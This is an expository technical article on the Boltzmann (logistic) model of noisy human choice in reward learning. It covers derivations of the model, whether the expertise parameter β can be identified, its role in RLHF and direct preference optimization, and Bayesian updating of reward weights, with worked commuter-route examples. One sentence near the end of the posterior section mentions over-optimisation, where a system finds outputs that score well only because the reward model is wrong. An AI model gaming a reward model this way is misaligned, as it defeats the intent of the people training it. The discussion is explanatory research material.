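# Boltzmann models of noisy choice in reward learning and the role of the expertise parameter

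## The logistic model of a noisy choice between two options

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program infers what a person values from their choices. Engineers use it when they cannot write down the goal themselves. For example, nobody has a formula for a pleasant drive, but most people can pick the better of two drives. People sometimes pick the worse one because they are tired or hurried, or because the two are close. A program that treated every choice as correct would draw wrong conclusions from these mistakes, so it needs a model of when and how often people make them. The usual choice is the Boltzmann model, in which a person tends to pick the option they value more. This tendency grows with the difference in value, and a single number, the expertise parameter β, sets how strong it is.

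### Two routes to work

Take a user (the person whose values the program has to infer) who can drive to work in two ways. Route A follows the coast, takes 40 minutes and rates 4 out of 5 for comfort. Route B is the motorway, 30 minutes, comfort 2. These measured properties are the features of a route. With time in tens of minutes, the feature list φ(A) is (4, 4) and φ(B) is (3, 2). The reward weights, w, are the hidden numbers that say how much the user cares about each feature. Suppose they are −1 for every ten minutes on the road and +1 for every point of comfort. The reward of a route is the weighted sum of its features, so A is worth −4 + 4 = 0 and B is worth −3 + 2 = −1. The reward gap, d, is the difference:

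d = w · (φ(A) − φ(B)) = (−1)(1) + (1)(2) = 1

The features and the choices are on record. The weights are not, and inferring them is the whole task. The Boltzmann model supplies the link:

P(A over B) = σ(βd) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βd))

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. It maps zero to one half and large positive numbers to values close to 1. With β = 1, this user takes the coast road on about 73 mornings in 100. The table gives the chance of picking the better route for two gaps and three levels of expertise.

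| Reward gap | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 73% | 95% |
| 2 | 73% | 88% | 99.8% |

The figure 73% appears twice because the formula depends on β and d only through their product. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) points out that, for the same reason, nobody can tell β from the size of the weights without first fixing a scale. Adding the same amount to both rewards also has no effect, so roadworks that add ten minutes to both routes leave the probability of choosing each one unchanged.

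The formula is simplest in terms of log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the two options' probabilities. Under the Boltzmann model, the log-odds equal βd, so they are linear in the gap d. Increasing βd by 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The probability changes fastest at a tie, where its slope is β/4, and hardly changes once the gap is large.

Bierlaire, in *Derivation of the logit model*, works out the two limits of β. At β = 0 the user chooses each route with probability 1/2, whatever the rewards. As β goes to infinity the user always takes the better route, unless the two are exactly tied, when each is equally likely. In this limit a choice becomes a hard constraint on the weights. One trip along the coast would rule out any weights that make ten minutes matter more than two points of comfort. At any positive finite β, the same trip only makes those weights less likely.

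The expertise parameter β is often called the rationality coefficient. Many papers on reward learning, like physicists, call 1/β the temperature, and a higher temperature means noisier choices. With more than two options, the model gives each one a probability proportional to exp(β × its reward), a rule that computer scientists call softmax and economists call multinomial logit.

Route choice is a realistic example. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a 2024 project that used 110 million Google Maps trips to learn how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The fitted reward function had 360 million parameters, and recommendations based on it improved route quality by 16–24%. Rawat and Rust know of no larger published application of this kind of inference.

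### Luce's choice axiom

Many curves are S-shaped, so using the logistic curve needs a reason. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects about two dozen such reasons. Three matter most for reward learning because each gives β a different meaning.

The oldest of the three comes from the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, who in 1959 proposed the axiom that removing an option doesn't change the relative odds of choosing the others. Suppose there is a third route, C, and the user takes A, B and C on 50%, 25% and 25% of mornings. If snow closes C, Luce's axiom implies that the user's chance of taking A becomes 50/(50 + 25), or two in three, so the odds of A against B remain 2 to 1. Economists call this property independence of irrelevant alternatives. People violate it, most famously when one option is nearly a copy of another.

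If each route has a positive score v proportional to its probability in the full set, the axiom implies that P(A over B) = v(A) / (v(A) + v(B)), but it doesn't relate v to reward. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) supplies that relation by strengthening the axiom to require that the ratio of the two probabilities depend only on the reward gap d, through some function ψ. The ratio of A to B times the ratio of B to C is the ratio of A to C, and the corresponding gaps add, so ψ(d₁) × ψ(d₂) = ψ(d₁ + d₂). Given that better options get higher probability, the only solutions are exponentials, ψ(d) = exp(βd) for some positive β. Odds of exp(βd) are equivalent to a probability of σ(βd).

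On this route β is just the constant in an exponent. The argument establishes that there is one and is silent about its size.

The argument from independence of irrelevant alternatives also needs at least three options. With only two, Pitis notes, any increasing function of the reward gap meets the condition. This is a problem because most data in modern reward learning consists of pairs. A condition that I. J. Good proposed in 1955, that odds must multiply, repairs the argument using only pairs. If a user prefers A to B at odds of 3 to 1 and B to C at 2 to 1, they must prefer A to C at 6 to 1, or 85.7% of the time. If the noise followed a normal curve instead, the first two figures would imply 86.5% for the third. Telling these percentages apart in real people would take several thousand repeats of the same question. Hamilton and colleagues report that the two models usually fit data about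 equally well. In practice, the case for the logistic model over the normal one rests more on convenient algebra than on evidence about people.

### A hidden error added to each reward

The second derivation starts with how the user values the routes. Each morning, the user values each route at its usual reward plus an error that varies from day to day, and takes the route with the higher total. The user knows both totals, so the choice looks random only to an observer who cannot see the errors.

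Suppose the errors are independent and all follow the same Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail to the right, for which the chance of an error below x is exp(−exp(−βx)). Write v(A) for exp(β × reward of A), and likewise for B. The chance that A's total falls below x is then exp(−v(A) · exp(−βx)). To find how often A wins, take every value x that A's total might have, multiply its probability density by the chance that B's total is lower, and integrate over x. The two exponentials combine into one and the integral comes to

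P(A over B) = v(A) / (v(A) + v(B)) = σ(βd)

β now has a physical meaning, as the inverse of the spread of the errors. Their standard deviation is about 1.28/β. For the user with β = 1 the typical error is larger than the whole gap between the two routes, which explains the 27 mornings in 100 on the motorway. At β = 3 it falls to 0.43.

The traditional justification for assuming Gumbel errors, from Thompson and Singh (1967), is that a sensation might be the largest of many small stimuli. The largest of many random quantities tends towards a Gumbel distribution in common cases, much as their average tends towards a normal distribution. But it is hard to see why a driver's opinion of a coast road should be a maximum of this kind. Yellott (1977) gives a better justification in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*. If someone choosing between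 a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk is instead offered ten identical servings of each, the chance of choosing coffee should not change. Among models with independent, identically distributed errors, only those with Gumbel errors guarantee this.

Yellott also proved that the Gumbel distribution is the only such error distribution that reproduces Luce's axiom once people choose among three options. It is not the only one for pairs, because some other, rather exotic distributions also make the difference between two errors logistic. A dataset of pairwise choices can therefore support the logistic curve but cannot reveal the distribution of the individual errors.

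A more consequential ambiguity is what the error stands for. In economics, as Rawat and Rust explain, it represents things that the person cares about but the analyst has not measured. If a user skips the coast road on Thursdays to drop a child at school, the choice looks like a mistake only because the feature list omits the school. In reward learning, the same term usually represents actual mistakes. The mathematics is identical, so a low β may mean a careless user or a poor set of features, and the name "expertise parameter" fits only the careless user.

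### The least committed guess about an imperfect chooser

In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) derive the model from Herbert Simon's idea that people satisfice, meaning that they settle for an option that is good enough. Suppose the user's average reward falls short of the best option's by ε. Many patterns of choice give the same average. For example, if three routes are worth 0, −1 and −3, and ε is 0.365, the user could be taking the best route about 88% of the time, the worst about 12%, and never the middle one. It would be strange to assume this pattern without knowing anything else about the user.

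We can avoid such assumptions with the principle of maximum entropy, which is to pick the most spread-out probability distribution (the one with the highest entropy) that still has the required average. This distribution is the Boltzmann model, in which each option's probability is proportional to exp(β × its reward). At β = 1, it gives the three routes probabilities of 70.5%, 26% and 3.5%. Each shortfall between zero and that of random choice corresponds to exactly one β, and a larger shortfall means a smaller β.

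For two options one can do the sum by hand. The user loses d whenever they pick the worse route, so

ε = d / (1 + exp(βd))

The most intuitive way to interpret β is through the shortfall, which is the average reward the user loses by sometimes choosing the worse option. When the two options' rewards differ by 1, the shortfall is 0.5 at β = 0, 0.27 at β = 1, and 0.05 at β = 3.

The two-option case also exposes a weakness in the argument. With only two options, the average reward already fixes the probability, so maximising entropy adds nothing. The shortfall also varies with the reward gap. At β = 1 it is 0.27 for a gap of 1, but 0.24 for a gap of 2 and under 0.05 for a gap of 0.1. A user who applied the same standard of "good enough" to every question would therefore need a different β for each. Getting one β for a whole questionnaire requires fixing the user's total reward across all the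 questions and maximising the entropy of all the answers together, which is a much more specific assumption than Simon's idea. Hamilton and colleagues report that Luce doubted whether maximum entropy belonged in the study of choice.

Other arguments also lead to the Boltzmann form. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) mentions one in which people spend energy on finding out which option is best, then argues that the field should look for richer models of human behaviour. Pitis takes the fact that so many arguments lead to the Boltzmann form as a sign that it is important. That may be right, but several of them share some version of the independence assumption, so their agreement is weaker evidence than their number suggests. None of them determines β, whose value has to come from data or from a convention.

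### From psychology to language models

The model is much older than its use in AI. In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone modeled comparisons between options as comparisons between noisy impressions of them, with normal errors. Ernst Zermelo derived the logistic version a year later to rate chess players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. The Boltzmann model with two options and β fixed at 1 is now known as the Bradley–Terry model. Luce's axiom followed in 1959, and by 1965 Holman and Marley had found the connection with Gumbel errors. The economist Daniel McFadden completed the analysis in 1974 and applied the model to consumer choices. The textbook chapter *Logit* (2009) describes it as by far the easiest and most widely used model of its kind.

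Computer scientists came to the model through inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000 and which works backwards from someone's behaviour to the reward function that would explain it. Early methods mostly treated the demonstrator's behaviour as hard constraints, which corresponds to β → ∞ in the model. Bayesian methods then brought in the Boltzmann distribution, so that a single clumsy demonstration no longer ruled out the true reward function. In 2008 Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced the maximum-entropy form. Rawat and Rust show that economists studying sequences of decisions had independently derived closely related equations, some of them two decades earlier.

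Demonstrations are hard to give, and comparisons are easy. In 2017 Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues applied the Boltzmann model to people's choices between pairs of trajectories, the paths that a robot or vehicle might follow. The same year Paul Christiano and colleagues replaced the weighted sum of features with a neural network. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trace how this work grew into RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a reward model on human comparisons and then train an AI system to score well on it. It became a standard way of fine-tuning language models. The comparisons come from annotators, the people who answer questions for a shared dataset, and for each pair in which an annotator preferred response A the reward model pays a penalty of

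−log σ(r(A) − r(B))

where r is the network's score. This is the Boltzmann model with β left out, or in other words set to 1.

Fixing β at 1 is harmless for a single user because the weights absorb the scale, and Bierlaire recommends that economists do the same. With many annotators, however, fixing β is a factual assumption about them. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) observe in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* that the usual fixed β assumes that everyone is equally reliable, and reliable to the same degree on every comparison.

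### Other quantities with the same name

The expertise parameter is easy to confuse with the central setting of direct preference optimization, which is also called β. Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced this method in 2023 to train a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Its β is the strength of a penalty on drifting away from the model that training started from. In the formula for the ideal trained model, β divides the reward, as a temperature would, and raising it keeps the new model closer to the old one. This β also ends up inside a logistic function, because the method substitutes β × log(new probability / old probability) for the reward in the Bradley–Terry formula. The expertise parameter is still in that formula, fixed at 1. An engineer chooses the strength of the penalty, and it does not measure how reliable the annotators were.

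A language model's sampling temperature also appears in a Boltzmann formula, but it controls the randomness of the model's output rather than describing how noisily people choose. When the model generates text, the software divides the score of each candidate next word by the temperature and then applies softmax. A model trained on the answers of very erratic people can still run at a temperature near zero, so that its output hardly varies.

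Notation varies even within the literature on choice. Rawat and Rust use σ for the temperature and β for the rate at which people discount the future. Bierlaire uses β for the reward weights and μ for the scale. *The Missing Coefficients* uses β for the weights divided by the temperature.

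## Separating the expertise parameter from the size of the reward

The user who takes the coast road on 73 mornings in 100 has weights of −1 for every ten minutes and +1 for every point of comfort, with β = 1. Now triple both weights and cut β to one third. The reward gap between the routes rises from 1 to 3, but βd is still 1, and the user still takes the coast road on 73 mornings. The same cancellation works for any positive number c and any pair of options:

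(β/c) × (cw · x) = β × (w · x)

where x is the difference between the two options' features. The pair (cw, β/c) therefore gives exactly the same choice probabilities as (w, β), and more answers will not help to tell them apart. A careful user with mild preferences leaves the same record as a careless user with strong ones.

The choices do determine the product βw, which we can call b. Bierlaire warns that a scale parameter still exists even when the data cannot identify it, and that it matters when someone applies the fitted model in a new context. Suppose an analyst estimates b from choices that people made at leisure, then uses it to predict what they will do in a hurry. The weights may carry over, but if β is lower when people hurry, the predictions will be too confident.

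Choices still reveal the ratios between weights, because β multiplies every weight equally. Whatever β is, this user will give up ten minutes for one point of comfort. For this reason, economists often divide all the weights by the weight on price, which turns them into amounts of money. Choices also reveal the ratios between reward gaps. If someone prefers A to B with log-odds of 1, and B to C with log-odds of 3, the reward gap between B and C is three times as large as the gap between A and B.

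The user's errors make this possible, because a user who never errs picks A over B and B over C every time, which reveals the order but not the distances. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version for sequences of actions. Given unlimited data and a known β, noisy comparisons between all possible stretches of behaviour determine the reward of every possible step. Noiseless comparisons never determine the reward's scale, and in some environments they leave much more undetermined. The distances matter when outcomes are uncertain, since the order alone cannot settle whether B for certain is better than an even chance of A or C. B is better if the gap between A and B is 1 and the gap between B and C is 3, but not if those gaps are swapped.

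Skalse and colleagues caution that this result relies very heavily on the exact form of the noise. The result also requires a single β for all questions. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that if each question may have its own β, any reward function that orders every compared pair correctly can fit the choice probabilities perfectly, so the probabilities no longer determine the distances between rewards.

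### Conventions that fix the scale

The simplest convention, and the usual one in RLHF, sets β = 1 and leaves all the size in the weights. Another gives the weights unit length (their squares add up to 1), so β is the length of b.

*The Missing Coefficients* instead uses weights that are non-negative and sum to 1. This suits its purpose of blending several specialised language models in proportion to how much a user cares about each one's specialty. Because the weights can't be negative, the commuter's features must record time saved instead of time spent, so that more of each feature is better.

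The table applies the conventions to two users. One has b = (1, 1) for time saved and comfort. The other considers only time saved and has b = (1.5, 0).

| Convention | Balanced user | Clock-watcher |
|---|---|---|
| β fixed at 1 | w = (1, 1), β = 1 | w = (1.5, 0), β = 1 |
| Unit length | w = (0.71, 0.71), β = 1.41 | w = (1, 0), β = 1.5 |
| Non-negative, sum of 1 | w = (0.5, 0.5), β = 2 | w = (1, 0), β = 1.5 |

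Each column describes one person whose behaviour doesn't change, but the clock-watcher has the higher β when the weights are scaled to unit length and the lower β when they are scaled to sum to 1. Neither value can therefore be a direct measure of how careful these people are.

β also depends on the units of the features. If the analyst records time in minutes instead of tens of minutes, the balanced user's b becomes (0.1, 1), and β under the sum-to-1 convention drops from 2 to 1.1 even though the user's choices stay the same. *The Missing Coefficients* deals with this by standardising each feature and then dividing the difference between two options by its largest component. That puts every question on the same range but discards how far apart the options are. Two summaries that differ greatly get the same predicted choice probability as two that differ slightly in the same proportions,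 although the Boltzmann model is meant partly to capture that distinction.

### Why the sum-to-1 convention identifies both w and β

*The Missing Coefficients* proves that the choice probabilities determine b if the questions vary enough for their feature differences to span the whole space. Suppose that b and b′ give the same choice probability on every question. The logistic function is strictly increasing, so they also give the same log-odds, and b · x = b′ · x for every feature difference x. The vector b − b′ is therefore perpendicular to every x. Because the feature differences span the space, only the zero vector is perpendicular to all of them, so b = b′.

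The argument so far does not depend on the convention that the weights sum to 1. With that convention, the entries of b sum to β, because b is β times the weights. Dividing b by that sum gives w.

The commuter example illustrates what "vary enough" means. The choice between the coast road and the motorway has x = (−1, 2), because the coast road takes ten minutes longer and is two points more comfortable. If the user takes the coast road 73% of the time, the log-odds are 1, so −b₁ + 2b₂ = 1. Many values of b satisfy this equation, including (1, 1), (3, 2) and (0, 0.5), which give β = 2, 5 and 0.5. Repeating the question would only make the 73% estimate more precise. But suppose the user also chooses between two equally comfortable routes, and takes the one that is ten minutes faster 73% of the time. Then b₁ = 1, so b₂ = 1, β = 2 and both weights are one half. More features require more questions.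 One of the paper's tasks, summarising radiology reports, has 29 reward dimensions, so a user would have to answer at least 29 suitably different questions, each often enough to estimate its probability.

The rule against negative weights is also needed. With time spent as a feature, the commuter's b is (−1, 1), whose entries sum to zero, so no β fits. The unit-length convention avoids this problem, and the same proof works for it if the length of b replaces the sum of its entries.

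All this seems to contradict Kaufmann and colleagues, who write that β cannot be identified without a calibration reward function, a reward the analyst already knows. They cite *Preselection Bandits*, but Bengs and Hüllermeier make a narrower claim there. They observe that a user's utilities and "degree of preciseness" are not separately identifiable, and that fixing the preciseness makes the utilities identifiable. They do not say that separating the two requires a calibration reward.

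The two positions are compatible because the value of β depends on the unit of reward. Under the sum-to-1 convention, that unit is the user's own total weight. If a person with β = 2 cared twice as much about everything and were half as careful, their β would still be 2, so the convention identifies β only relative to that person's total weight. A calibration reward supplies an outside unit, usually through questions whose correct answers the analyst knows in advance. If the reward gap between the answers to such a question is known to be 1 and a person answers correctly 95% of the time, their β is about 2.9 and can be compared with anyone else's on the same questions. The survey's statement is therefore right if β is meant to measure carefulness, as the name "expertise parameter" suggests, while the proof is right about a number that combines carefulness with strength of feeling.

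### A user who never errs

Suppose a user answers ten questions, each between two options whose rewards differ by 1 under the true weights, and gets all ten right. At β = 1, the probability of this record is 0.73 to the tenth power, or about 4%. It is 61% at β = 3 and 99.95% at β = 10. The probability keeps rising with β, so maximum likelihood, which picks the parameters that make the observed answers most probable, gives no finite estimate of β. If β is fixed at 1, scaling up the weights raises the probability in the same way, so their size has no finite estimate either.

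This happens whenever some set of weights explains every answer, which is possible even with an imperfect user. A user with β = 3 errs on about one such question in twenty, and so has a 61% chance of answering ten of them without an error. Small datasets will therefore often have no finite fit.

For models that give each option its own score, *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites the exact condition for the estimated scores to be finite, which Ford proved in 1957. However one divides the options into two groups, some option in each group must have beaten some option in the other. An option that wins all its comparisons violates this condition, and its estimated score becomes infinite. Requiring the scores to sum to zero, a common way to remove the arbitrary additive constant, doesn't prevent this.

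Fang and colleagues list two remedies, a penalty on large scores and a Bayesian prior. Choosing the most probable value under a prior is equivalent to fitting with a penalty. The estimate then depends on the remedy chosen. For the ten perfect answers, a normal prior on b with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 gives a best estimate of about 1.6, which predicts 84% correct choices at this gap. For the same ten answers, a standard deviation of 10 gives an estimate of about 5.2 and a prediction of 99.5%.

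A hard bound on the weights also stops the growth, but only if β is fixed. If β is free, it can grow instead. *The Missing Coefficients* puts a prior on β for its users, centred on 0.5, with 95% of the probability between about 0.07 and 3.5. This is a fairly strong assumption about people, and it will affect the results when there are few answers.

### When the value of β makes a difference

If the learned reward is used only to pick the highest-scoring option, the value of a single β shared by all the answers doesn't matter once b is known, because multiplying all scores by a positive number doesn't change their order. The same holds for multi-step plans. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) relies on a result of Skalse and colleagues that Boltzmann comparisons determine the total reward of every path up to an additive constant, and so determine the best policy. If β is unknown, the total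 reward is also known only up to a positive multiplier, which doesn't change the best policy.

A prior changes this, because giving w a normal prior with standard deviation 1 and fixing β at 10 is the same as giving b a standard deviation of 10. Changing β from 1 to 10 without changing the prior therefore moves the estimate in the example above from 1.6 to 5.2. With several features, it can also change the ratios between the weights. Bounded weights cause a similar problem. In *The Missing Coefficients* no reward gap can exceed 1, so fixing β at 1 would keep every choice probability between 27% and 73%, and the model could not represent a user who is right 95% of the time.

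The case is different when annotators vary in reliability, because a single reward scale can absorb only one β. If the annotators share the same weights, we can infer their relative values of β from their answers, but if their weights may also differ, we again can't separate β from the size of the weights. Hess and Train (2017) point out that some people have larger coefficients on everything, and that choice data cannot separate this from other differences in taste, although many published papers claim to have measured it.

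A single user's reliability may also vary from question to question or between types of feedback, such as comparisons and demonstrations. Fitting a single β can then change even which option scores highest. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* gives an example with three options, where the true log-odds for the three comparisons are in the ratio 1 : 1 : 5. For instance, a user might choose A over B 55% of the time, A over C 55% of the time, and B over C 73% of the time. The user favours A in both of its comparisons, but a Boltzmann model with one β, fitted to equal numbers of each question, ranks B first, with scores of roughly 0.64 for B, 0.52 for A and 0 for C.

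β matters again when something else competes with the reward. In RLHF this is usually the penalty for drifting away from the starting model, known as a KL penalty. Write λ for its strength, to keep it apart from the expertise parameter. *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models* (2024) gives the formula for the ideal trained model: the new probability of a response is proportional to its old probability times exp(reward/λ). Take two responses that were equally likely at the start, with a reward gap of 1 and λ = 1. The trained model gives the better one 73% of the time. If the annotators had been three times as consistent, a reward model with β fixed at 1 would have learned a gap of 3, and the figure would be 95%. More careful annotators thus push the model further from its starting point, even if they care no more about the difference.

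An engineer can undo such a uniform change by adjusting λ. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that dividing rewards by their standard deviation, a common step in training, is also equivalent to changing the strength of the penalty, and that principled ways of choosing these settings are still lacking. Without any penalty, the scale has no effect. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) states as a theorem that the ideal model then always gives the highest-scoring response, and minority preferences disappear from its output.

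The penalty can also fail when the data contain no errors. If annotators always prefer one response to another, the fitted reward gap between them is infinite, and *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) shows that the ideal model then never produces the losing response, for any finite λ. In direct preference optimization, a larger λ only makes the model approach this result more slowly. According to the paper, typical preference datasets are likely to cause this problem unless training includes some further restraint.

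Finally, β matters when the quantity of interest is a nonlinear function of the reward. Bengs and Hüllermeier consider a search engine that shows a user three of five links, with the aim of maximizing the average value of the link chosen. In their model, the chance of choosing a link is proportional to its value raised to the power γ, so γ corresponds to β and the reward is the logarithm of the value. In one example, the user chooses the links in the proportions 1, 0.681, 0.572, 0.543 and 0.171. If γ = 1, the engine should show the best two links and the worst one, because a poor third link draws fewer choices away from the best two than a decent one would. If the same proportions came from a user with γ = 20, the links would be nearly equal in value and the engine should show the top three. If γ = 0.05, only the best link would have much value, and the engine should show it with the two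 worst.

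## Updating beliefs about reward weights from a user's answers

With a choice model and a scale in place, an analyst can start to infer the weights. The standard method is Bayesian inference, which gives every candidate set of weights a probability and revises these probabilities after each answer. The analyst begins with a prior, the probabilities before the user has answered anything. For each candidate w, the Boltzmann model supplies a likelihood, the probability that someone with those weights would have answered as the user did. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood and rescales the products so that they add up to 1. The result is the posterior:

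P(w | answer) ∝ P(w) × σ(±β w · x)

Here x is the features of A minus the features of B, the sign is plus if the user chose A and minus if the user chose B, and ∝ means "proportional to". The posterior after one answer becomes the prior for the next. If the user's mistakes on different questions are independent, the order of the answers makes no difference.

The β in this formula is the value the analyst assumes, which may not match the user's real reliability. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir) applied the method to demonstrations and described its version of β as the "degree of confidence" in the expert's ability to choose well. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) includes β explicitly in the likelihood, while *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021) uses β = 1.

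The prior is a second assumption. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior within fixed bounds for an analyst who knows nothing about the rewards, and a prior that peaks at zero if most rewards are probably negligible. For planning problems, where a few goals matter a lot and most states hardly matter, they prefer a prior with peaks at the low and high ends of the range.

### Four mornings

Suppose the analyst considers only two sets of weights for the commuter. A relaxed commuter has the original weights, −1 for every ten minutes and +1 for every point of comfort, so the coast road's reward is higher by 1. A hurried commuter has a weight of −3 for every ten minutes and the same weight for comfort, so the coast road's reward minus the motorway's is −3 + 2 = −1, and the motorway is better. The analyst has no idea which type the commuter is and gives each a probability of one half.

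On the first morning the user takes the coast road. At β = 1, a relaxed commuter does this 73% of the time and a hurried one 27% of the time. The priors are equal, so the probability that the user is relaxed rises to 73%. A second trip along the coast raises it to 88%, and a third to 95%. On the fourth morning the user takes the motorway, and the probability falls back to 88%.

The calculation is shorter in odds. The ratio of the two likelihoods, σ(β)/σ(−β), equals exp(β), so each trip along the coast multiplies the odds by exp(β) and each trip on the motorway divides them by exp(β). Three trips along the coast and one on the motorway therefore multiply the odds by exp(2β).

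| Assumed β | Odds that the user is relaxed | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% |
| 1 | 7.4 to 1 | 88% |
| 3 | 403 to 1 | 99.75% |

The same four mornings of answers can support anything from a guess to near certainty, depending on the β the analyst chose beforehand. The answers also reveal little about whether that β was chosen well. Even if β = 3 is correct, a relaxed commuter errs on 5% of mornings and so has about an 18% chance of making at least one mistake in four.

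Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, make the same point for reward functions in general. As the assumed β rises, the posterior concentrates on fewer reward functions. If the user makes a mistake, the likelihood of the true reward function falls exponentially in β. At β = 10, if a relaxed commuter carelessly took the motorway once, the odds would be 22,000 to 1 against the commuter being relaxed.

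The reward models used in RLHF usually have no posterior. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes, engineers normally fit them by maximum likelihood, which returns a single reward function. In the commuter example, that method picks the relaxed weights for every positive β, so its output is the same whether the evidence amounts to 73% or 99.75%. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) gives this lack of uncertainty as a reason to learn a distribution over reward functions. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes a growing body of work that uses uncertainty about rewards in language models. One aim is to limit over-optimisation, in which a system finds outputs that score well only because the reward model is wrong about them.

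### Computing the posterior

In practice, reward weights can take any value, so there are infinitely many candidates. The simplest way to handle them is with a grid. Barnett and colleagues simulate a restaurant recommender with three weights. They divide each weight's range, from −10 to 10, into steps and apply Bayes' rule at every grid point. This method is transparent, but the number of points grows exponentially with the number of weights. With nine values per weight, three weights need 729 points, seven need 4.8 million and nine need 387 million.

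Sampling avoids most of this work. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (Stanley, Zhang and Lewis, 2025) replaced the full grid with a particle filter, a much smaller set of candidate weights, each with a probability. In tests with up to nine parameters, the filter's results always correlated with the full grid's at more than 0.993.

The most common sampling method is Markov chain Monte Carlo. A program starts from some set of weights and proposes a small random change. It accepts the change if the posterior is higher at the new weights, and otherwise accepts it with a probability equal to the ratio of the new posterior to the old. After many steps, the program has visited each region of weights in proportion to its posterior probability. Because the program uses only the ratio of the two posteriors, it doesn't need to calculate the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

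Comparisons suit this method well. In *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) used 66 comparisons between recorded Atari games and drew 100,000 samples from the resulting posterior in about five minutes on a laptop. They had already trained a neural network to reduce each game to a short list of features, so testing a proposed reward function took only a few multiplications. The older method for demonstrations would have taken more than ten hours per sample, because the program has to work out the best way to play under each proposed reward function.

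The Laplace approximation takes even less computation. The analyst finds the most probable weights, measures how sharply the logarithm of the posterior curves there, and uses the normal distribution with the same peak and curvature. This is reasonable for comparisons with linear rewards and a normal prior, because that posterior has only one peak. For a large neural network, however, the curvature matrix would be too big to store. Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, therefore apply the approximation only to the last layer (about 512 parameters) of a language-model reward model. The resulting posterior includes uncertainty about how to weigh the network's features, but not about the features themselves.

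### How much each answer narrows the posterior

The Gaussian approximation also gives a formula for how fast the uncertainty shrinks:

posterior precision ≈ prior precision + β² Σ p(1 − p) Δφ Δφᵀ

Precision is the inverse of variance, so a higher precision means a narrower posterior. With several weights, it is a matrix, because the posterior can be narrow in one direction and wide in another. The sum runs over the questions, Δφ is the feature difference (x above), and p is the model's probability that the user picks the first option. Shen, Sun and Ton give the version with β = 1 in *Reviving The Classics* (2025). The factor β² appears because the model uses the weights only after multiplying them by β.

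The factor Δφ Δφᵀ determines which combination of weights a question measures. For the coast road against the motorway, Δφ is (1, 2). If the prior has standard deviation 1 for each weight and the analyst asks this question ten times at β = 1 and p = 73%, the standard deviation along the direction (1, 2) falls from 1 to 0.30. The standard deviation at right angles to that direction stays at 1, however often the analyst repeats the question. Larger feature differences add more precision, as long as they don't make the answer obvious.

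Obvious answers add little because the information in an answer is proportional to its variance, p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the user picks a given option. The variance is 0.25 for a toss-up, 0.20 at p = 73%, 0.045 at 95% and 0.0025 at 99.75%. If the feature differences are the same size, it takes about a hundred questions at 99.75% to match one toss-up. Shen and colleagues compare such questions to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals almost nothing about how good either player is.

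Approximate methods can update too little when a user's answer is surprising. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) updates a reward model with a Kalman filter, a technique for tracking a moving object from noisy measurements. The filter's update shrinks towards zero as the predicted answer approaches certainty, which is sensible if the user gives that answer. But if the filter's noise setting is constant, the update also shrinks towards zero when the answer is completely unexpected, whereas exact Bayesian inference would shift the weights considerably.

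The remaining factor, β², makes the assumed expertise so influential. For questions near a tie, raising β from 1 to 3 multiplies the precision gained from each answer by nine and can shrink the posterior to as little as a third of its width. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* proves that one answer can provide at most β²/4 of information about a reward gap. It also shows that deciding whether a gap is +δ or −δ with a 5% chance of error takes at least 324 answers if βδ is 0.1 and at least four if βδ is 1. When βδ is small, halving β roughly quadruples this minimum.

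The user's answer doesn't appear in the precision formula. It affects the values of p by moving the posterior's peak, but at given weights a surprising answer adds as much precision as an expected one. The posterior can therefore be narrow even when the user's answers keep contradicting the model's predictions.

### Simulated choosers with known values

If the model and the assumed β are both correct, the posterior converges to the true weights. Barnett and colleagues prove this for random questions and any known β that is positive and finite. On average, each answer raises the log-odds of the true weights over any rival that predicts different probabilities, and these gains add up without limit.

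Stanley and colleagues measured how well this works with few choices. In their simulation, a chooser picks one of two ways to give points to itself and another player, where every payoff is a random whole number from 1 to 5. The chooser's weight on its own points is fixed at 1 to set the scale. Its weight on the other player's points, called its altruism, lies between −1 and 1. An observer starts with a normal prior and updates it by Bayes' rule after each of 24 choices, using a Boltzmann likelihood.

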